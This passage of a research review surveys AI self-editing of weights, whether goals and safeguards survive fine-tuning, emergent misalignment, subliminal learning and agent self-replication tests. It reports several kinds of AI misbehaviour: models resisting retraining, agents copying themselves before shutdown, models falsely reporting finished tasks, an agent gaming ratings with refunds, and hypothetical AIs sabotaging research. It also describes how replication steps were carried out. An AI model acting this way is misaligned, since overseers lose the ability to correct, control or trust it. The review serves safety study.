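The accuracy of finished answers hardly changed. The gain is still useful, because users want answers that finish and the edited model spends fewer tokens on endless reasoning. But like Astra's gain, it came from removing an obstacle to an existing ability. Once nearly all answers finish, edits of this kind have little left to improve. A different sampling setting or a higher token limit might also recover some of the unfinished answers without changing any weights.

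### Why the gains did not add up

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the final model contains the edit from session 8 and nothing from sessions 1 or 2. They plot the accuracy of the "model in use" after each session and describe it as only rising, from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%.

The line also rises partly because of the order of the sessions. The check compared each new edit with the original weights, not with the edit it would replace. If session 8 had come before session 2, the same procedure would have replaced a model scoring 63.8% with one scoring 61.3%. The eight sessions are best understood as independent attempts at the same task, two of which clearly succeeded. No edited model was built from an earlier one, so the sessions can't show whether repeated self-editing continues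 to work.

### Smaller models

The researchers gave the same task to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, and each failed in its own way:

- **2 billion.** Nine in ten of its pieces of code failed to run. It wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights", and it made no edit.
- **4 billion.** It added random noise and made other guesses, and ran 17 paired tests. The original weights solved 40–50% of the problems in each test and the edited ones solved none. It went on adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and withdrew them all only at the end.
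- **9 billion.** It also added noise, and tested the result on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any damage. It then submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, differed from the others less in its edits than in its experiments, because it measured before changing anything and dropped what failed. But the evidence for a trend is thin, since it comes from one session per size on this task, within a single family of models. At the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model also withdrew its edit. It improved itself only in the sessions with shorter answers, which the smaller models did not get.

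### Repairing a damaged copy

A second task allowed a cleaner comparison, because all four model sizes worked under nearly the same conditions and a solution was certain to exist. The researchers copied each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal weights. The largest model's damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. The researchers told the model only that some values were corrupted, not where or how.

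After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162 in any other matrix, which correctly identified the damaged matrix. The model then capped every weight there at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 other matrices that it had wrongly identified as damaged. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the layer 30 matrix would have given 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes prevented much of the possible recovery.

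The repair also raised scores on six tests with images, although the model had worked only with text. The damaged copy scored 7.3% on these tests, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. None of the smaller models repaired its copy at all. The one with 9 billion weights printed a table in which the damaged matrix differed from the others by a factor of eight, but did not mention the difference.

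An undamaged model directed the whole repair, so Fan and colleagues go too far in comparing it to an injured animal healing itself. The damaged copy mostly produced broken or repetitive text and could hardly have directed the repair. The repair also filled the damaged rows with new values that bear no relation to the original weights. It worked because the model can tolerate moderate noise in those rows. When the researchers were choosing the strength of the damage, they found that noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread left accuracy almost unchanged. Restoring an old checkpoint would be a better remedy in practice, so the task's value is in showing that the model could trace a fault to its cause in the weights.

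### Edited models that make the next edit

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, supplied the step that Fan's sessions lacked. Their system keeps each accepted edit, and the edited model becomes the editor in the next generation. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, and again allowed no gradients. In each generation:

1. The current model answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each.
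2. In eight separate sessions, it studies its answers, hidden states and weights, and writes a program that produces an edit. No edit may change a matrix by more than a tenth of its overall size.
3. The software tests all eight edits on a fixed set of 500 hidden problems, called the gate.
4. If the best edit beats the current model on the gate, the software merges it into the weights.

Over five generations, the score on the gate rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On 500 held-out problems, the score rose by less, from 76.30% to 77.75%. This difference is expected when the best of eight edits is chosen on the same gate every time. Even if none of the edits had any effect, the highest-scoring one would usually appear to help by chance.

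Zhang and Li's experiment is the closest so far to a language model that improves by building on its own edited weights, but its gain of 1.45 points is so small that it may not be real. Fan's tests, with 490 problems and eight answers to each, had a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Zhang and Li used a similar number of problems but half as many answers to each. They also published held-out scores only for the original and final models, so the first edit alone could account for the whole gain.

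The experiment also does not show that the editor got better at editing. Zhang and Li write that the editor improves together with the model, but they did not have the original model write edits in the later generations for comparison, which is the kind of test that gave the best evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Later editors could also read the programs and results of earlier ones, so any improvement in editing might come from these records and not from the weights. The gains mostly shrank and the fifth generation found nothing, so the search looks more like it was approaching its limit than speeding up, though five generations are too few to be sure.

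### The case for self-rewriting

Fan and colleagues nevertheless consider self-rewriting a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement. Their main argument is that training needs gradients, a lot of memory and specialised software, while their method needs only what is already required to run the model. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Unlike a longer prompt or more reasoning, the improvement requires no extra computation per answer. A deployed model could correct its failures between tasks, and a robot could do so between attempts at a job. Each edit is a short program, so people can read it, compare it with others and undo it.

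They also expect stronger models to be better at this, and an improved model could then edit itself again. It is plausible that stronger models would do better, given how badly the smaller ones handled their own test results. Whether repeated editing would help depends on whether edits can do more than remove obstacles, and no experiment has yet shown a model writing a substantial new ability into its own weights this way. Gradient training changes billions of weights at once using a precise signal for each, whereas the models making these edits had a few dozen tests to find a useful change.

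Franzen quotes Maxime Fournes, head of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, as saying that successful weight editing could accelerate dangerous progress. Fan's group writes that each new version a model makes of itself should be evaluated for safety as well as for performance on the task, and "confirmed by a person before it is used".

Their own sessions did not go that far, because the check before submission covered only mathematics. Yet the edit in session 8 altered 48 layers that process every kind of text. In Zhang and Li's system, the software merges an edit as soon as it raises the score, though a person can inspect or reverse it afterwards.

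## Whether goals and safeguards survive changes to the weights

The same weights determine how well a language model solves equations and what it refuses to do, so a change aimed at one can affect the other. Theorists have argued that a capable agent would protect its goals while it improved itself. Experiments on language models suggest that ordinary training gives no such protection. Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, meaning its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests.

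### The argument that agents protect their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all capable systems would protect their goals from modification. He had in mind a system that compares the expected results of its possible actions and picks the action that best satisfies its goals. The system would evaluate changing its goals in the same way, using the goals it has now.

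*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later restatement of the argument, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. If the robot changed its goal to collecting stamps, it would then collect stamps and win few games. That result is bad by its present goal, so it would refuse the change, though it would accept one that made it a better player. Self-improving systems would therefore change their abilities freely and keep their goals fixed. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

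*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the argument depends on how an agent calculates the value of its future. At every step, an agent in the paper's model chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function, picking the combination with the highest expected total utility. It may calculate that utility with its current utility function or with the new one, and it may or may not take into account that the new one will change its behaviour.

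A small version of their chess example shows the difference. An agent has ten games left, gets 1 point for each win and expects to win six. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives 1 point for every game, won or lost. After the switch, it would have no reason to look for good moves and would win only one game, by luck.

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later play to be | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
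|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Good or bad, which makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As good as now | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Worse after a switch | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its utility function, so it could do itself serious harm by accident. The hedonistic agent wants to switch to a utility function that gives it a perfect score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it may then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score. They proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will modify itself only in ways that keep its behavior optimal under its original utility function. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases its expected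 utility.

The theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers realised that they had wanted a patient tutor for beginners, they might propose a correction that cut the expected wins from six to two. A realistic agent would resist it. The agent could also cheat without changing its utility function, for example by altering the chess program so that it always reports a win. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. A system that relied on proofs might be unable to establish this because of the Löbian obstacle.

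### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In an example from an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, when she no longer wants it blue.

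The critic who gave this example replies that Marian acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still has the goal, and pressing the button is a necessary step towards it.

In Everitt's classification, an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal will press the button, but another kind of agent may not. For AI, the practical question is which kind of agent training produces, and logic can't settle that. One of the paper's authors accepted in the discussion that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than pure rationality. In some experiments, language models have acted to prevent developers from retraining their values.

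### Goals that nobody can find in the weights

The agents in these theorems can keep their utility function while changing everything else, because it is a separate part. A trained network has no such part. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system able to improve itself would therefore have good reason not to. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

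His argument starts from the difference between what training rewards and what a system learns to pursue. Suppose an AI gets a reward for every paper clip it makes and has always made them by bending metal. It may have learned to value bending metal rather than making paper clips. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may find that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward, but by the first AI's standard it wastes metal. The successor also has a reason to get rid of the first AI as a competitor.

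Researchers have seen AIs learn goals that differ from what they were rewarded for. In one experiment Salib describes, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every available key before opening the last chest.

An AI could easily copy the code that calculates its reward, but its learned goals are "spread chaotically across billions of parameters". The AI would have to find and interpret these goals before it could pass them on or check that an edit had left them intact. People face the same unsolved problem when they try to align an AI, that is, give it the goals they intend.

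Salib also considers ways around the problem. An AI could make exact copies of itself, which would have identical goals. But if the goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, every copy is a competitor. The AI could instead build faster hardware without changing its weights, though people would have many chances to notice, and he suspects that thinking much faster might also change its priorities.

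Whether an AI chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so and aligning a successor. Salib expects recognition of the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

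AI systems that are reluctant to improve themselves may have little say in the matter. A commenter in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively...* says that if AI systems can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. This is already partly true. AI companies use their models for coding and research, and Fan and colleagues' model edited its weights on the researchers' instructions, with the aim of raising a mathematics score. Salib suggests that a small number of reluctant AIs could cooperate to resist, and even sabotage human research. That would take far more independence than Fan and colleagues' experiments gave the model.

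The inability to read weights may also be temporary. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI systems will eventually understand and edit their own weights, or design a successor that is easier to understand. They would then change themselves in ways they preferred, which people might not like. Such a system would no longer have Salib's reason for restraint.

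Salib argues that an AI whose goals had been altered would want to keep the new ones rather than undo the change, so the original AI would have to predict the drift before it happened. A developer outside the system can restore an old checkpoint, but only after noticing that something has gone wrong.

### Harmless data that weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning experiments test something more modest than goals, namely whether behaviour from earlier training survives later training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models of the time, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They used three kinds of training data:

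- **Harmful examples.** Ten harmful requests with harmful answers were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful request. The training cost less than $0.20.
- **Obedience examples.** Ten examples with no toxic content taught the models to put obedience first. Both models then complied with almost any harmful request.
- **Ordinary examples.** Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, also weakened the safeguards, though less.

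The result for ordinary data matters most for self-improvement, because no one has to intend harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their safety training, or that training to be helpful works against refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues more specifically that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that routes harmful requests to refusals. This would explain why safeguards break so easily and why developers can often recover them.

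### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change much more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, then asked them open-ended questions about topics such as power and harm. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models became broadly misaligned on these questions, although they could still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

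Papers disagree about how often this effect occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest. The disagreement is partly due to how the effect is measured. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, changing the judge or the threshold can substantially change the score for the same answers, and the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

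*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small details of the training data had a large effect. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the same models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Narrow bad data can clearly cause broad misbehaviour, but the rate measured in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another.

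The spread may occur because fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character that the model learned to imitate from its original training text, because the model infers a bad intention from the data, or because of the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the idea that the misbehaviour draws on something already in the weights.

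Remedies often work only in part. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model's description of a picture scored 95 for misalignment before further training on harmless data and 55 after it. The persona paper cites a study in which three remedies reduced misaligned answers, but particular prompts, some of them entirely harmless, still triggered them. A safety test that didn't include such a prompt would miss the remaining misaligned answers.

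People chose the bad data in these experiments, but a self-improving system could produce its own. Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands because this avoided penalties. If engineers overlooked a trick like that, later updates would keep reinforcing it, and the model might also start to cheat on other tasks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

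1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student" model fine-tunes on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

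In some cases, the student names the teacher's animal much more often than before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that this happens only when both models share a base model.

A toy network shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose it has one adjustable weight, w, and two outputs: a number output equal to 2w, and a wolf output, representing a liking for wolves, equal to 3w. The teacher and student both start at w = 1, where the outputs are 2 and 3. The teacher's w has since risen to 1.5, so its outputs are 3 and 4.5. The student trains only until its number output is also 3. This raises its w to 1.5 and its wolf output to 4.5, although no training example mentioned wolves. In a network built differently, the wolf output might equal −3w, and learning the same numbers would lower it.

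*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation for real models. The student can learn the right trait from a pattern in the teacher's numbers only if the same internal structures connect the pattern to the trait in both models. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so the trait does not lie in the numbers' meaning.

A model that trains on its own output always meets this condition, and so does a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on its predecessor's output. A successor trained from different random weights would largely escape the effect. But Nief and colleagues found that it is fragile even between identical models. It depends on the rank of the adapter, the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change a weight matrix. (Astra's edit, which altered a single direction in each matrix, had rank 1.)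 These were the results for wolves with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights, which mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning:

| Rank of the adapter | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights without an adapter, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. With a rank-32 adapter, leaving them out of the test cut the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply.

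More serious traits than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on number sequences picked up a habit of replying in French after a female name and a tendency to cheat in a chess game. They showed these traits less strongly than their teachers, and they also trained with adapters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so testing only for the teacher's known faults is not enough. Inspecting the change in the weights might help, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify such traits from the student's adapter without the training data.

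### Safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that other researchers had already put through self-training. They call an unintended turn for the worse during self-improvement "misevolution". The models included:

- **Absolute Zero.** These versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, had set and solved their own programming problems. The tests included HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests.
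- **AgentGen.** This version of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, had trained on planning tasks in environments that a language model generated. It faced 2,000 safety test cases.
- **SEAgent.** This agent operates a computer and had practised on progressively harder tasks chosen to suit its abilities. It faced 140 risky situations.

Every Absolute Zero and AgentGen model became less safe, and SEAgent got worse in most risk categories. After self-training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously refused or avoided. Shao and colleagues note that safety declined even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, much as ordinary data had weakened the safeguards in Qi's experiments.

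Part of the decline may have other causes. Some of the Absolute Zero models started from base versions of Qwen2.5, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants and so had fewer safeguards to lose. A more capable model may also succeed at a harmful task that its predecessor would have tried and failed, and some tests count this as a loss of safety. SEAgent's lost refusals are harder to explain this way.

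After one Absolute Zero model had gone through self-training, a short round of safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below the level before self-training.

Freezing the weights does not prevent misevolution. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights, which stayed fixed while the agent kept notes from earlier tasks. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without the notes in its input, but only 54.4% with them. When it was told to treat the notes only as a reference, it refused 66.9%.

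Later studies have mostly examined this kind of misevolution. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the tests with stored experience and self-made tools, but not those with self-trained weights. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows how an agent can save an unsafe but successful method as a skill and reuse it. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified their instructions, memory or tools failed 1,105 of 3,435 safety tests (32%), while unmodified agents failed 833 (24%). The benchmark searches for situations that cause trouble, so these rates don't predict how often agents would fail in normal use.

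### From one update to many

Most of these experiments measured the effect of a single training run:

| Experiment | Changes measured in sequence |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data (Qi) | One training run |
| Traits passed through numbers (Nief) | One teacher and one student |
| Emergent misalignment (*An Emergent Mirage*) | Repeated cycles, with data chosen by researchers |
| Self-training with Absolute Zero (Shao) | One run of 200 steps, tested every 10 steps |
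| Customer service agent with a memory (Shao) | 100 rounds, with fixed weights |

In the Absolute Zero run, the share of safe answers to HarmBench fell gradually as training went on, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the damage is cumulative. The customer service agent, by contrast, behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to hand out refunds to earn good ratings.

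None of these experiments measured a model's goals or safeguards over a long series of its own updates, so any claim about the effect of hundreds of self-chosen updates is an inference. If each update removed 1% of the remaining refusals, 37% would be left after 100 updates, which a product that updated every five hours would reach in about three weeks. But the loss might level off, or a later update might reverse it, as happened in the cycles of misalignment and realignment.

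Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety test before each change takes effect, keeping checkpoints that have passed, and having a person review any change to an agent's basic goals or safety rules. In Zhang and Li's self-editing system, such a test could be part of the gate that every edit must pass. The test would need new questions regularly, or the system would come to favour edits that happened to pass the old ones.

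## Tests of whether AI agents can copy their weights to other computers

If an AI agent copied its weights to a computer outside its developer's control and started them there, the developer could no longer test or correct that copy, restore it to an old checkpoint, or switch it off. Researchers have therefore tested whether agents can do this without human help, and several AI companies have named this ability in their risk thresholds.

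An agent in these tests copies its checkpoint with an ordinary command, installs the necessary software and starts the new copy, whereas a neural network quine outputs its own weights. The agent doesn't need to know what the weights contain, so these tests measure skill with computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication as setting up a complete working replica on other machines, including the agent's program code and the software it runs on as well as its weights.

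### What lasting replication requires

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, introduced a benchmark called *RepliBench*. It divides self-replication into four parts: an agent would have to obtain its weights, acquire money or computing power, start a working copy on new machines, and keep that copy running outside human control for long periods.

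An AI agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its own weights, but a closed model's weights are stored on its developer's protected servers. A copy would need money mainly to keep running. Renting an Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, costs $100 to $200 for two days, according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026). At that price, a copy that needed eight H200s would have to earn $400 to $800 a day or run on hardware that someone else was paying for.

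### RepliBench

RepliBench consists of 20 families of tasks in isolated test environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI tested seven leading models on them.

| Requirement | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Transfer a model's weights from a protected server | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud company | Strong on cloud websites and cryptocurrency payments, some success at getting money from simulated people, complete failure at an identity check |
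| Starting copies | Start a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Models struggled |
| Staying in operation | Set up a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled to build anything robust from scratch |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is lenient, because a model that completes a task in 6.7% of attempts has a 50% chance of completing it at least once in ten.

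Good scores on the component tasks also don't guarantee that an agent can replicate. If each of the four requirements had a 60% chance of success and the agent got one try at each, it would meet all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore infers only that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, since one that can do them all might still fail. Low scores may partly reflect unwillingness rather than inability, because some models reported finishing a task without having done anything, or refused after recognising that the environment was simulated.

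AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 exceeded 60%. Models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

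### The dispute over the first successful copies

A few months before RepliBench, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could replicate themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they built an agent around each model and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end.

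The agent based on Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one based on Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, succeeded in 5 of 10. Neither ever refused. The rates are uncertain because there were so few trials, with 95% confidence intervals of about 56% to 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama.

Some trials took more than 30 steps and required problem-solving. In one, the usual tools for checking whether a network port was free were missing, so the agent wrote a replacement in Python and corrected it over about seven rounds. Some failures were basic. In three trials, the Llama agent did not work out how to replicate. For example, it didn't recognise that a copy needs a running model as well as the program around it. Another agent suspected a conflict between two programs and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the trial.

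The researchers gave each agent much of what it needed, starting it in a folder that held its weights, its code, a start script and scripts for launching the model. The success rates are for copying within one machine, which had eight Nvidia A100 chips and could run two copies at once. Pan and colleagues report that copying between two connected computers also worked in an earlier set-up with compressed models, but they give no success rate for it. They left acquiring money or hardware to future work. The trials behind the success rates therefore tested only one of AISI's four requirements, starting a copy. They would not count as self-replication under the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which requires copying to other machines.

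The tests used open weights because a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 runs only on its developer's servers, so an agent that copied its own code would still depend on the original model. A later paper on the work, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations had tested the sub-tasks separately and that this one was the first to test the task from beginning to end.

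The online essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* accepts that the agents copied their weights and code and adapted to errors, but says they did not technically meet the threshold for autonomous replication proposed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The dispute is therefore more about what counts as autonomous replication than about what happened. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, but the experiment was new in showing that a general-purpose model could work out the steps and repair its mistakes. It did not test whether the model could get its weights out of a guarded system.

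Pan and colleagues also showed an agent telling its copy to make another copy, and an agent copying itself before a shutdown. The researchers gave the instruction in both cases, in the second through code they had added to the agent, so these runs show that the agents could copy themselves but not that they tend to.

### Results from 2026

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both models copied the weights of an open Qwen model rather than their own, so any copy they started had Qwen's abilities.

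Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested much smaller hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asking whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the whole model. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

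A separate experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware in the tests.

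In comments quoted by Nolan, the software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a further criticism, that the model controlling the process ran elsewhere. A lasting replicator would have to run on the devices it had reached. Anthropic concedes part of this in its paper, which according to Saxton describes the results as an upper bound and states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

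The two experiments also used different models. Gemma ran on the TV boxes, while GLM-5.2 completed the copying task on cloud computers. Zhou and Freeman predicted in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

### More copies, but no better ones

Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies might double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, but they would all have the same weights and so the same abilities.

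Copies could still inherit useful notes as well as weights. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The improvement came from these notes, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its code while its weights stayed fixed.

The most capable models are the hardest to copy. Qwen2.5's 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes a little over three hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Some leading models reportedly have more than 5 trillion weights. At the same precision and speed, 5 trillion weights would take up 10 terabytes and need more than nine days to transfer, and the copy would then need a data centre to run in. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a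 cybersecurity expert said that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is not currently feasible because of the resources it would take.

A model could also reproduce by distillation, but this takes a lot of computation and loses much of the parent's ability. Hintze trained a network from random weights to imitate Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After about two days on an H200 chip, the new network had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on a set of benchmarks.

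### Copies that go on changing

Copying and weight changes together could produce different lines of models. Suppose a program copies the one-weight network with w = 2, then trains one copy towards a target of 3 and the other towards 5. Later copies of each would inherit its new weight, forming two lines. Similarly, one copy of a language model might fine-tune itself on programming and another on customer service. If some lines made more copies than others, they would become more common, and natural selection could begin.

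This is an inference for language models that fine-tune themselves between copies. Hintze discussed the possibility but did not test it, and knew of no study in which models inherit training data, vary it and are selected based on the results.

Hintze tested random weight changes in transformers with 10,761 weights. Each model outputs a short program that copies the model's weights and slightly alters a few of them. The program's text also contains a controller for a simple game in which the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Models with better controllers had more offspring. At each of four mutation rates, Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a copy differed from its parent in about one weight on average.

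The controllers' average score rose from 50% to only 57–60% before progress stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. The code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 characters, so a mutation that altered the text usually damaged the program's ability to reproduce.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a two-character error turned the instruction for altering the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this error produced exact copies and never had defective offspring, so they took over, and evolution stopped. Hintze then tried preventing models identical to their parents from reproducing, but all 80 populations under this rule died out.

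Fine-tuning might avoid some of these failures, because gradient steps change weights in a direction that reduces error instead of at random. But selection would still favour whatever produces the most working copies, so a lineage that skipped risky updates could outnumber one that kept updating itself to improve.

Models might also lose abilities that do not help them reproduce. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model passed on a text, and its successor started from random weights and trained on that text. The text included 100 facts, but selection depended only on how accurately and efficiently the models copied themselves. The first model correctly answered questions about all 100 facts. After 300 steps, its descendant still copied itself but correctly answered questions about only 84.

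## Company reports of AI building its successors, and the rules that apply

The leading AI companies report progress in using AI to build AI, but in nearly all of it, models help people design and train new models. The models write code, run experiments and find faults, and a training run then sets the successor's weights by gradient descent. Some successors start from existing weights and others from random ones, and the companies' published measures don't show which.

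### How much of the work Claude does

In June 2026, Anthropic published several measures of Claude's part in its own research and engineering in *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their importance |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Quantity can rise faster than useful output |
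| Researchers' estimates of their output with AI, compared with none | 4 times (median of 130 people) | People often overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speed-up Claude achieved on code that trains a small model | About 52 times, up from 3 times a year earlier | Depends on how slow the original code was |

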